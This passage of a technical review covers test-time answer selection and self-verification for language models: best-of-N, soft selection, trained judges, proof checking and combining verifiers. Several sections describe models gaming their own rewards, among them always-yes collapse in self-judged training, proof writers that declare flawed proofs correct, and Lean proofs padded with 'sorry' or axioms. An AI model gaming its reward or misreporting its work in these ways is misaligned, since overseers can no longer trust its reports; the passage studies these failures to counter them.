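The simplest remedy is to stop at the right number of samples, N. In the first example, ten samples give 88% accuracy, but the right N can't be determined from the judge's scores alone. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune procedure estimates it using answers whose true quality is known. It converts the judge's scores to ranks and finds the N at which average true quality stops rising. For problems with short final answers, an answer key could be used once to measure true quality, and the system could then use the chosen N on new problems. This works only if the judge makes similar errors on the new problems. If the curve of average true quality against N has several turning points, HedgeTune could also settle on the wrong one.

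Soft best-of-N keeps the full pool and picks each answer with probability proportional to e^(λ × score), so it doesn't always return the answer with the highest score. A low λ makes the choice nearly random, and a high λ gives ordinary best-of-N. Suppose a pool of 100 contains one persuasive error with a score of 1.0, 30 correct answers with 0.9 and 69 ordinary errors with 0.3. Ordinary best-of-N returns the persuasive error. With λ = 10, soft selection returns a correct answer 91% of the time. If the pool had only one correct answer and 98 ordinary errors, it would return the correct answer 25% of the time. Like voting, soft selection depends on correct answers being more common than the errors that compete with them.

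Khalaf and colleagues tested the method on 60,000 answers to one prompt, using a reward they made misleading only for the top-scoring answers. When the reward was misleading for the top 5%, soft selection with the best λ raised average true quality by about 10% over ordinary best-of-N, starting at around 50 samples. They also trained proxy rewards on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels wrong. Where quality rose and then fell, tuning N or λ kept it near the peak. Some proxies were misleading from the start, and for those the best policy was to ignore the reward.

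Huang and colleagues propose InferenceTimePessimism, a method with stronger guarantees. It discards answers that score below a threshold and picks among the rest in proportion to how far they exceed it. This caps the ratio of how often the search returns an answer to how often the model writes it. With a cap of ten, persuasive errors that make up 1% of samples could make up at most 10% of returned answers, however large the pool.

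They compared it with best-of-N on GSM8K, using 8,192 samples from the small model Phi-3-Mini and four separate reward models. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the model without selection:

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
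| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The method prevented a loss of accuracy with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the two strongest. Switching to a better reward model helped much more than changing the selection rule. The comparison favours the new method, because Huang and colleagues chose its best setting but left N fixed at 8,192 for best-of-N.

### Penalties for unusual answers

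If a reward model overrates answers that are unlike its training data, a system can lower the scores of unusual answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this with a method they call caution:

1. They collect ordinary answers from the language model to the GSM8K training problems.
2. They train a small predictor network to reproduce the internal features that the reward model computes for these answers.
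3. For each new candidate, the program measures the predictor's error, which tends to be larger when the answer is unusual.
4. It subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward and returns the answer with the highest result.

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote up to 512 answers per problem, and OASST scored them. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512:

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
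|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty only | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

Caution removed most of the fall in accuracy on GSM8K and raised the peak. The predictor was trained only on GSM8K problems, but its penalty also helped on MATH-500, which has harder math problems, and on BigBench-Hard, a set of reasoning tasks outside mathematics. On those two benchmarks, selecting answers by the penalty alone was more accurate than combining it with the reward, so the reward model was making the selection worse.

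Larger predictors reproduced the reward model's features more closely but led to lower accuracy, apparently because they could also reproduce the features of unusual answers. The choice of features also mattered. When the predictor learned the outputs of a random network rather than the reward model's features, accuracy on GSM8K at 512 samples reached at most 74.9%.

Some of the penalty's benefit probably comes from formatting. A penalty that favours familiar-looking answers would also favour the expected format, so it could raise accuracy without detecting any errors in reasoning. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution to a word problem first out of 1,000. That solution lacked the required marker before the final answer, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. The accuracies on MATH-500 are also suspiciously low. In the LatentSeek experiments,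 a model with half as many parameters, though from another family, solved 54.8% of those problems without search.

### What has to hold for self-reward

All of these experiments used separately trained reward models, except Stroebl and colleagues', which used unit tests, so none measured whether accuracy rises and then falls when a model judges its own answers. But the mathematics requires only that each answer has a score, which Huang and colleagues note can come from the model itself.

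Whether accuracy falls or levels off with more search depends first on how finely the model scores its answers. If it gives each answer a single verdict, accuracy on a given problem can only level off, as LatentSeek's did for a time. Averaged verdicts, graded scores and token probabilities also separate high-scoring answers from each other, so accuracy can fall if the highest-scoring answers are worse than those just below them.

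A test with known answers can show whether more search lowers accuracy, but it needs many samples. A persuasive error that occurs once in 1,000 samples would rarely appear in a test with 16 samples per problem. With 10,000 answers, the top 1% contains 100, which is enough to estimate their accuracy. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, self-judgement still improved as the pool grew to 200 answers, so any fall in that setting would have to occur with a larger pool.

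A model judging itself may also have a weakness that a separate reward model doesn't share, because the errors it rates most highly can be the ones it makes most often. Suppose 30% of samples are correct, 40% contain the model's usual mistake, and the judge scores that mistake highest, followed by correct answers and then other errors. Accuracy with N samples is then 0.6^N − 0.3^N, which falls from 30% with one sample to 27% with two and 12% with four, so the best N is 1. A penalty for unusual answers wouldn't help, since the mistake is the most typical answer, and soft selection would still return it more often than the correct one.

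That caution applies more directly to searches that change a model's internal state, because they can reach states that ordinary sampling would almost never produce. For example, LTPO's search found a wrong answer whose confidence reward was higher than the correct answer's. Yu and colleagues tested their penalty only on finished answers from ordinary sampling, so whether it would catch such cases is unknown.

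## Training a model to judge its own answers

Exact match can't score answers to an unsolved problem, but it can be used to train a judge that can. Training problems come with correct answers, so a program can label each of the model's answers right or wrong and reward the model when its verdicts agree with the labels. A search can then use the trained judge on new problems without an answer key. Because the model wrote the labelled answers, they include the typical mistakes that a prompted judge tends to accept.

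### One round of training

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters in this way. The same model solves the problems and judges the answers. Each round has six steps:

1. The model writes eight answers to each of 128 mathematics problems.
2. A program compares the 1,024 final answers with the answer key and labels each one right or wrong.
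3. The program drops answers that are malformed, too long or without a single final answer. It also drops every problem on which all eight answers were wrong.
4. From the rest, it picks 128 answers to a wide range of problems, half of them right and half wrong.
5. The model reads each problem with the chosen answer and gives eight verdicts. A verdict earns a reward if it agrees with the label.
6. An update to the weights makes the verdicts that earned more than the average for that answer more probable, and the others less so.

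Step 4 balances right and wrong answers so that the model can't get a high reward by always replying "correct". If 90% of the answers were right, that strategy would earn 90% of the possible reward without any checking. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, it earns only 50%.

The update in step 6 is zero if all eight verdicts on a wrong answer are "correct", because they all earn the same reward and none is above average. The model therefore learns directly only from mistakes that it sometimes catches. If it always accepts a mistake, it can stop doing so only as a side effect of training on other answers.

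### Effects on solving and selection

After 1,000 rounds, the models trained only to judge solved about as many problems as models trained only to solve, and wrote much shorter answers. The table shows averages over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Model size | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to judge | Tokens, trained to solve | Tokens, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
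| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Chen and colleagues suggest that a model trained to judge detects when its solution is going wrong, so it uses fewer words on pointless checks. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 plant mistakes in the opening steps of solutions to 1,545 problems. The 7-billion-parameter model recovered more often after training to judge than after training to solve. Training to judge may also help for a simpler reason. In the paper's formulas, the judge receives the problem and the answer but not the reasoning, so checking the answer may often mean solving the problem again.

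The comparison doesn't show how much either kind of training helped, because it leaves out the untrained models. On MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 70.9% after training to solve and 74.7% after training to judge. The same model scored 71.2% with no extra training in the earlier experiments with final-answer confidence. Training to solve therefore seems to have been a weak baseline on that benchmark, though the set-ups may differ.

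For test-time search, the more important result is whether the trained judge improves on majority voting. Chen and colleagues tested this with the smallest model, combining the votes for each answer with the model's verdicts. Each cell gives the accuracy of plain voting, then of voting with verdicts:

| Training | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% → 3.3% | 52.2% → 52.4% | 22.4% → 22.3% | 14.3% → 10.7% |
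| To solve | 0.0% → 0.0% | 54.2% → 53.0% | 23.4% → 23.6% | 15.8% → 13.6% |
| To judge | 3.3% → 6.7% | 55.2% → 56.4% | 25.8% → 27.2% | 16.2% → 16.2% |

After being trained to judge its answers, the model beats voting by only one problem out of 30 on AIME and six out of 500 on MATH-500. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the untrained model's verdicts had lowered the score by 3.6 points, and training stopped this loss.

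Training the model to alternate between solving and judging worked better than training it only to solve. Alternating gave average accuracies of 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3% for the three sizes. It also beat training only to judge at the smallest and largest sizes, but not at 3 billion parameters, where the two were nearly equal.

### Ranking a model's own programs

A larger experiment with programs found clearer gains. In *Primal Generation, Dual Judgment*, Jiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had each model write 64 programs per problem and used tests to label each program correct or incorrect. They divided the programs into groups of four, kept the groups that contained both kinds, and trained the same model to rank the programs in each group. The reward is the share of correct-incorrect pairs that the model puts in the right order. A group with two correct and two incorrect programs has four such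 pairs, so a ranking that gets three of them right earns 0.75. This partial credit makes the reward denser than a single right-or-wrong verdict.

Jiao and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B-Thinking on LiveCodeBench with four programs per task:

| Program writer | Judge | Single attempt | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Untrained | 65.4% | 68.7% |
| Untrained | Trained | 65.4% | 70.4% |
| Trained | Trained | 68.5% | 72.6% |

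When the untrained model wrote the programs, training the judge increased the gain from selection by 1.7 points, from 3.3 to 5.0. The rest of the improvement came from the trained model writing better programs, although it was never rewarded for writing them. A single attempt by the trained model was almost as accurate as the untrained model's best of four.

Jiao and colleagues also trained the model to imitate correct rankings from the same data. This made it better at judging answers but did not improve its ability to write programs. They conclude that the improvement in program writing depends on rewarding rankings that the model produces itself.

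### Classifiers that read hidden states

A judge can also be a small network attached to the model. Du, Dong and Ning (2025), in *Latent Thinking Optimization*, trained a separate classifier on the hidden states a model computes while solving a problem. They used Huginn-3.5B, which reasons through 32 rounds of internal computation instead of writing out steps. For each training problem, they sampled five answers, labelled each as correct or incorrect, and trained the classifier to predict the label from the hidden states. The classifier can't work without Huginn, because its only input is Huginn's hidden states.

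The program then applies soft best-of-N selection to the classifier's scores to choose an answer, because always returning the highest-scoring answer could favor answers that the classifier mistakenly scores too high.

| Model | GSM8K: single attempt | GSM8K: vote | GSM8K: classifier | MBPP: single attempt | MBPP: vote | MBPP: classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn-3.5B | 32.6% | 33.3% | 38.5% | 27.8% | 28.8% | 29.9% |
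| Llama-2-13B | 30.6% | 41.7% | 53.4% | 24.7% | 26.3% | 32.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 36.8% | 52.9% | 56.5% | 31.5% | 33.4% | 38.8% |

The classifier beat voting in every row, on both word problems and short programs. But using Huginn's own written evaluations to correct its answers lowered its GSM8K accuracy to 26.2%. Hidden states can therefore hold information about correctness that is missing from a weak model's written evaluations. All of these models are old, and a stronger model's evaluations may already include more of this information.

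A classifier can rank answers well but improve search only slightly. On SVAMP, another set of school-level word problems, the classifier ranked right answers above wrong ones almost perfectly, but using it to select answers raised Huginn's accuracy only from 51.7% to 53.8%. The ranking measure pools answers to different problems, so a classifier can score well on it by recognising hard problems. Huginn's sampled answers to each problem may also have been mostly the same, which would leave little to choose between.

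### Predicting the reasoning from the answer

*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* uses a separate inverse model as the judge. This model starts as a copy of the solver, a version of Qwen3-0.6B, and learns to predict the solver's reasoning from the question and the final answer. A candidate's score is the average log-probability that the inverse model assigns to the tokens in the candidate's reasoning. If the answer is right, the reasoning should resemble the reasoning that usually leads to that answer.

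Training on the reasoning behind correct answers wasn't enough, because the inverse model tended to ignore the answer. The method therefore adds a penalty for each problem with both right and wrong samples:

penalty = max(0, 1 − (average score of right samples − average score of wrong samples))

The penalty disappears once the right samples lead by at least 1. It requires correctness labels during training, but the finished judge does not.

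This judge did much better than voting on Countdown, with a selection error of 3.1% compared with 24.7%. On the 472 GSM8K problems with both right and wrong samples, the judge chose a right answer on 76.5% and voting on 75.4%, a difference of about five problems, which is well within what chance could produce.

The near-tie on GSM8K hides two large effects that almost cancel out:

| Problems | Number | Inverse model | Majority vote |
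|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, most samples wrong | 1,387 | 92.9% | 38.8% |
| Countdown, most samples right | 2,096 | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| GSM8K, most samples wrong | 141 | 38.3% | 19.3% |
| GSM8K, most samples right | 331 | 92.7% | 99.7% |

On GSM8K, the inverse model gained about 27 problems where most samples were wrong and lost about 23 where most were right. According to the paper, it does worse on GSM8K than on Countdown because a Countdown answer is a complete arithmetic expression, which reveals much of the solution, while a GSM8K answer is a single number. The inverse model's best result is therefore on Countdown, where it isn't needed because an ordinary program can check an expression by calculating its value.

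### Always-yes collapse

In all of these methods, the labels come from outside the model, so a judge that is too lenient gets a lower reward. Training loses this protection when the model's verdict on an answer becomes the reward for writing that answer. Suppose an instruction has three requirements and the model's answer meets two of them. The model can raise its reward from 2/3 to 1 by writing an answer that meets all three, or by wrongly judging that its answer meets the third. Training updates the same weights in both cases, and the reward doesn't show which change occurred.

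A model trained on its own verdicts can learn to accept every answer, which Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) call always-yes collapse in *Soft-SVeRL*. They trained Command R7B, a small model from Cohere, to follow instructions with several requirements, using its own verdict on each requirement as the reward. Its score on IFEval, a benchmark whose requirements a program can check, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 training steps. Once the model accepts everything, good and bad answers get the same reward, so training can no longer improve them. The model is also biased toward acceptance from the start, because it tends to be overconfident about the kinds of answers it writes most easily.

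Soft-SVeRL keeps the model as its own judge but adds three safeguards:

- **Repeated votes.** The model judges each requirement several times, which makes the reward less noisy.
- **Training as a judge.** The model also trains on requirements with known labels, and on its recent answers where the votes were clear. At least 75% yes votes count as a pass, and at most 37.5% as a failure.
- **A penalty for yes votes.** When an answer has failed at least one requirement, the method penalises yes votes on any requirement of that answer.

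The penalty is crude, since an answer that fails one requirement may still meet the others, making its yes votes on those correct. The model scored 74.8% with a strong penalty and 75.6% with a weaker one. Adding the model's recent answers raised this to 76.3%, and using eight votes instead of three raised it to 77.0%.

These runs lasted only 100 steps, so they don't show whether the safeguards would still work after 400. The gain is also small compared with the gains from using other judges. With GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B as judges, Command R7B reached 84.2% and 85.0% after 500 steps, and with a rule-based program it reached 88.9%. Using a frozen copy of the original model as the judge avoided the collapse over 200 steps, but left the score at 73.8%. Preventing collapse didn't remove this model's main limit, which was how well it could judge.

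### Judging proofs

Exact match can't label a proof, because a proof has no short final answer to compare. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) instead had human experts score a model's proofs of competition problems as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound with minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). They then trained a judge to predict these scores, with a reward of 1 minus the absolute difference between the judge's score and the expert's.

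The judge could earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while describing a fault that wasn't there. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts grade the judge's written analyses and trained a second judge, the meta-verifier, to do the same. Multiplying the first judge's reward by the meta-verifier's grade raised that grade from 0.85 to 0.96 on average, while the first judge's predicted scores stayed as accurate as before.

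The next step was to train a proof writer, starting from the judge's weights. When Shao and colleagues asked a writer for a proof and an assessment of it together, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the separate judge easily found errors. They changed this by rewarding both parts:

reward = 0.76 × score of the proof + 0.24 × (1 − error in the self-assigned score) × quality of the self-analysis

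If the self-analysis is otherwise flawless, the rewards are:

| Judge's score for the proof | Score the writer gives itself | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 |

When a proof has failed, the model gets a higher reward for admitting it than for claiming success. It can't raise its reward by approving every proof it writes, because a separate judge sets the score.

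As the proofs improved, their faults became harder for people to find, so Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. The judge analyses each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks any fault it reports. Confirmed faults determine the label, and a proof gets a 1 if no analysis finds a genuine fault. These labels entirely replaced the experts' labels in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the automated labels agreed well with expert opinion, but if every analysis misses the faults in a proof, the judge is trained to treat that proof as correct. Formal checkers are another possible source of labels, and *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to supervise judges of proofs written in ordinary language.

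At test time, the finished writer both writes and checks the proofs. It produces 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then revises the best proofs until one passes all 64 analyses, for up to 16 rounds. According to expert graders, this search solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90.

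### Successors to DeepSeekMath-V2

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) applied these techniques to a general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which reached the gold-medal threshold on the 2025 IMO problems. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), Moshkov, Ge and colleagues entered the official 2026 competition with three versions of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Their system scored 30 out of 42 points, one above the gold threshold. They kept most of DeepSeekMath-V2's reward design but dropped the reward for self-analysis, so a proof-writing model can reach this level without it.

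Two of the three versions judged the proofs during the search, with eight votes each, and the search accepted a proof only if all 16 votes gave it full marks. Moshkov and colleagues tested this rule on 300 proofs from a separate set of problems, using the grades of three outside models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) as the standard. The likelihood ratio in the last column is the share of correct proofs accepted divided by the share of wrong ones accepted:

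| Judge (all votes must agree) | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 22.8% | 2.4 |
| Version trained by reinforcement to write proofs | 12.4% | 64.2% | 2.9 |
| Version trained on examples of proofs and judgements | 4.5% | 69.1% | 6.9 |
| Both trained versions together | 1.1% | 81.3% | 17 |

Training to write proofs made the model a much stricter judge but hardly improved its ability to tell correct proofs from wrong ones. Training on examples that included judgements improved this ability more. These comparisons are rough, and the last one depends on just two wrong proofs. The two trained versions worked well together because they made different mistakes. One version accepted eight wrong proofs, and the other rejected six of them.

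Rejecting 81% of correct proofs did limited harm in this search because a rejected proof stayed in the pool, where the system could revise it or still submit it at the end. Accepting a wrong proof was worse because it could end the search on that problem.

### New domains and harder problems

There is little evidence on whether this training transfers to new domains. Chen and colleagues' models became better at judging another model's solutions, with accuracy rising from 45.6% to 62.3% for the smallest model and from 64.5% to 69.5% for the largest. But all the problems were mathematical, and Jiao and colleagues tested only programming. The best evidence comes from Du and colleagues, whose classifier improved mathematics results even when trained only on everyday-reasoning questions. A single classifier trained on all their datasets did about as well as specialised ones.

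Trained judges help on harder problems, but they can still overrate failed proofs. Jiao and colleagues' method raised best-of-four accuracy from 73.7% to 82.3% on medium LiveCodeBench tasks and from 47.5% to 52.5% on hard ones. At the 2026 IMO, the judges overrated the proofs for the two problems that the system failed to solve. They never accepted either proof unanimously, so the search rightly continued until time ran out, but their scores implied a total of about 32 points instead of 30. The three outside models made almost the same error, so a judge from a different developer wouldn't have corrected it.

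The choice of training data may contribute to this weakness. Chen and colleagues drop problems that the model got wrong every time, Jiao and colleagues keep only groups with a correct program, and the inverse model's penalty needs at least one correct sample. These filters make sense because a comparison needs both right and wrong answers. But they also remove most cases where every answer is wrong, so the judge gets little training in rejecting all the candidates, which it may need to do when a new problem is too hard for the model.

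## Where checkable rewards fail and how to combine the two

Exact match can reject a correct answer because of how the model wrote it, or accept one that the model reached by faulty reasoning. These errors carry over to judges trained on exact-match labels and to experiments that use exact match as an upper bound. Exact match also gives a search no guidance before the first success. Other fixed checks have similar faults. Unit tests, for example, can pass incorrect programs.

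### Correct answers that the checker rejects

To compare an answer with the key, a program has to find the answer in the text, put it into a standard form and decide whether the two are equivalent. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, September 2026) audits four widely used programs that do this. Xin took 2,990 answers from mathematics benchmarks, made up 2,000 more in the same style, and rewrote them all in ways that keep the meaning, such as adding a full stop or writing 1/3 as 12/36. Rejecting such a rewrite is always an error, so nobody has to grade the results by hand.

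| Checker | Accepted | Rejected | No verdict | Main cause of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0% | Spaces and punctuation (50%) |
| Three-stage check with SymPy | 87.3% | 0% | 12.7% | Unreduced fractions (52%) |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% | 20.1% | 0% | Spaces and punctuation (93%) |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% | Spaces and punctuation (74%) |

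(Each row covers only the kinds of answer that the program is supposed to handle.)

The last two rows show the same library with different settings, which disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. Most of the library's errors came from things that are easy to fix, like a final full stop or a line break, though earlier work had blamed such failures on the difficulty of reading LaTeX.

The three-stage check tests for identical text, then for numbers within 0.01% of each other, then for algebraic equivalence. Among the answers it could parse, it never rejected a correct one written in a different form. But because of the 0.01% tolerance, it accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct number was 10,000 or more, such as 10,001 for 10,000, and none when the correct number was smaller. This fault can't affect AIME answers, which never exceed 999.

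These rates don't show how often a checker wrongly rejects correct answers in real model output, because models don't produce the rewrites in the same proportions as the audit. Xin cites a rejection rate of about 38% for correct answers in real output, but that figure comes from another study. It also includes cases such as unreduced fractions, which some graders would reject on purpose.

False rejections can also make self-judgement look worse than it is. Suppose a model is right half the time on every problem, its own judgement raises this to 70%, and the checker rejects one correct answer in five at random:

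| | True accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 50% | 40% |
| Self-judgement, eight samples | 70% | 56% |
| Exact match, eight samples | 99.6% | 98.3% |
| Recovery by self-judgement | 40% | 27% |

Exact-match search loses little accuracy, because it can keep sampling until a correct answer is in a form the checker accepts. Self-judgement search settles on one answer, so the checker rejects a fifth of its correct answers. If the checker instead rejected every correct answer to the same fifth of the problems, all three accuracies would fall by the same proportion and recovery would stay at 40%, although exact-match search would waste its whole budget on those problems.

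### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A model can also make two errors that cancel out, or guess. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, call a solution a false positive if its final answer is correct but its reasoning is not. (This is a different group from the Wang and colleagues who studied majority labels, and their false-positive rate is the share of matching answers with flawed reasoning, not the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts.)

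Researchers tested Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on competition problems, using best-of-N, weighted voting and two forms of tree search. People then checked the solutions step by step for missing steps, faulty logic, wrong calculations and misunderstood concepts, ignoring small slips that didn't affect the answer. Counting missing steps makes this definition of an error fairly broad, since a solution can skip a step without containing anything false.

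False positives appeared with every model, benchmark and search method tested, and more sampling did not make them rarer. Even GPT-4o was poor at detecting them, so models could not replace human readers for this task.

Wang and colleagues found coverage more vulnerable to false positives than the other measures, because it needs only one match among all the samples. Suppose a model has no sound way to solve a problem but reaches the right number by bad reasoning in 2% of attempts. With 100 attempts, it would get credit for the problem 87% of the time. An exact-match search would count the match as a success and return a worthless solution. The effect is probably small on school-level problems, where Brown and colleagues found that nearly all matching answers had valid reasoning.

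Exact match accepts a correct final answer even when the reasoning behind it is flawed. This doesn't matter to a user who needs only the answer. But exact-match labels count a judge as wrong when it rightly rejects the flawed reasoning, and a judge trained on those labels learns to accept flawed reasoning that reaches a correct answer.

### Waiting for the first success

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected number of attempts E satisfies a simple equation. The search always makes one attempt, and with probability 1 − p it is then back where it started:

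E = 1 + (1 − p) × E, so E = 1/p

| Chance of success per attempt | Average attempts needed | Attempts for a 95% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 29 |
| 1% | 100 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 |

The number of attempts needed can differ widely from the average. With p = 0.001, a search that stops after 1,000 attempts has a 37% chance of finding no correct answer, in which case all 1,000 attempts have the same score.

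Even a mediocre judge can reduce the number of steps a model writes before it finds a correct solution, if the judge can assess unfinished work. Suppose a solution has three steps, and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, so a full attempt succeeds one time in 1,000. With exact match alone, the model would write about 3,000 steps on average before it succeeded. With a perfect judge of single steps, it would write only 30 on average, because it could retry each step until it was right.

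Now take a judge that accepts 90% of right steps and 30% of wrong ones. Only a quarter of the steps it accepts are right, so a finished solution is right one time in 64. Returning the first finished solution would therefore give an accuracy of 1.6%. But if exact match checks each finished solution and the search starts again after a failure, it succeeds after about 533 steps on average. Even if every judgement takes as much computation as writing a step, the total is about a third of what exact match needs alone. (The example assumes independent errors. A judge that always rejects the right first step would prevent the search from ever succeeding.)

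### What a proof checker adds

For unsolved problems in mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can replace exact match. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. The checker examines every step, so a proof that reaches a right conclusion through bad reasoning gets no reward. The Kepler conjecture and Fermat's Last Theorem both have formal proofs.

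The reward is still sparse, though. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A system gets credit only if it proves or disproves the conjecture in Lean. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%).

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement means what the mathematician intended. Suppose the conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but someone accidentally writes "some even number" in the formal version. Lean would then accept the one-line proof 4 = 2 + 2. As one safeguard, people can write the statement before any system attempts the proof. According to the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the Formal Conjectures project publishes statements of this kind for research problems.

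Lean code written by an AI needs further checks. Lean lets a user leave a gap in a proof with the word "sorry", or add an assumption as an axiom, so a reader must check that the final theorem depends on neither. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, also points out that Lean itself has had a bug that made it unsound, so it could accept a false proof. The post still treats Lean code as important evidence once it has passed these checks.

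Another limit is that most research papers have no formal version, so a system that works only in Lean may have to re-prove results it could otherwise cite.

### Ranking with self-reward and accepting with a check

A search can use self-reward to decide what to try first and an outside check to decide what to accept:

1. The model writes a set of candidate answers.
2. It judges them and puts them in order.
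3. The outside check tests them in that order.
4. The search returns the first one that passes, or no answer if none does.

Using the model's judgement to choose which candidates to check first helps most when the check is slow or expensive, such as a long test run or a human expert's review. Suppose 5 of 100 candidates are correct. Checking them in random order takes about 17 tests on average to find the first correct one; the general formula is (n + 1)/(k + 1), where k of n candidates are correct. If the model accepts 4 of the 5 correct candidates and 19 of the 95 wrong ones, checking those 23 first, again in random order, reduces the average to about 5 tests.

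This judge would be nearly useless on its own, because only 17% of the answers it accepts are correct. If a sound checker then tests the candidates, the judge's mistakes slow the search but don't make the final answer wrong. Even the correct candidate it rejected stays in the queue, so it can still be checked.

In mathematics, the work can be divided further, with different models for different tasks. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (2026) describes a project on equations from plasma physics. Google's Gemini DeepThink wrote the proof, Anthropic's Claude Code turned it into about 10,000 lines of Lean, and Lean's check determined whether the proof was accepted. A mathematician supervised the work. Gemini's later advice was less useful because Claude could usually make the tactical decisions itself.

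When no outside check exists, a judge from another model family can serve as a less reliable substitute. In tests by Agrawal and colleagues, such a judge recovered far more of the possible gain than self-checks did.

### Weaver

Many judges together can do better than one if the system can identify the reliable ones. In a test by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B wrote the answers, and 33 reward models and model judges with 7 to 72 billion parameters scored them. When each was used alone, the best selected a correct answer up to 37.5 percentage points more often than the worst.

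With plenty of labelled answers, a program can learn how much weight each judge deserves. This beat a plain average of the scores by up to 11.2 points. But with labels for only 1% of the data, accuracy fell by 20.1% on average. Their method, Weaver, instead infers the weights from agreement between judges, as mentioned earlier, and needs few labels:

1. It converts every score to a common scale and then to a yes or no, and drops the least useful judges.
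2. It uses a small labelled set, typically five to ten questions, to estimate the share of answers that are correct.
3. It measures how often each pair of judges agrees.
4. It finds the error rates that best explain these agreements.
5. It combines the verdicts on each answer into a probability of being correct, and returns the answer with the highest one.

Step 4 works because two judges who both respond to correctness will agree more often than chance. Let π be the share of answers that are correct, and let a and b be the shares of correct and wrong answers that a judge accepts. If the judges' errors are independent, then for judges 1 and 2:

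share both accept − (share 1 accepts × share 2 accepts) = π(1 − π) × (a₁ − b₁) × (a₂ − b₂)

The left side can be computed without labels. The difference a − b measures how well a judge separates right answers from wrong ones, and three judges give three such equations for the three unknown differences.

Suppose half the answers are correct, so π(1 − π) is 0.25, and the left side is 0.06 for judges 1 and 2, 0.03 for 1 and 3, and 0.02 for 2 and 3. Dividing by 0.25 gives products of 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08. The only positive solution is 0.6 for judge 1, 0.4 for judge 2 and 0.2 for judge 3, so judge 1 deserves the most weight. (Weaver fits the equations for all pairs at once and doesn't solve them three at a time.)

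In step 5, each acceptance multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by a/b, and each rejection multiplies them by (1 − a)/(1 − b). For example, a model that is right 30% of the time gives an answer that one good judge accepts and two poor judges reject. The good judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, while each poor judge accepts 60% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. The odds that the answer is correct are 3/7 × 9 × (2/3)², or about 1.7, which is a probability of 63%, although a majority vote would have rejected it.

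Weaver reached an average accuracy of 87.7% on reasoning and mathematics benchmarks, about the level of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. It improved on majority voting by 13.5% and on an unweighted average of the judges' scores by 17.1%, so the unweighted average did worse than majority voting. Running 33 judges on every answer takes a lot of computation, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a single small model with 400 million parameters to imitate the combined score. It kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and used up to 99.97% less computation for judging.

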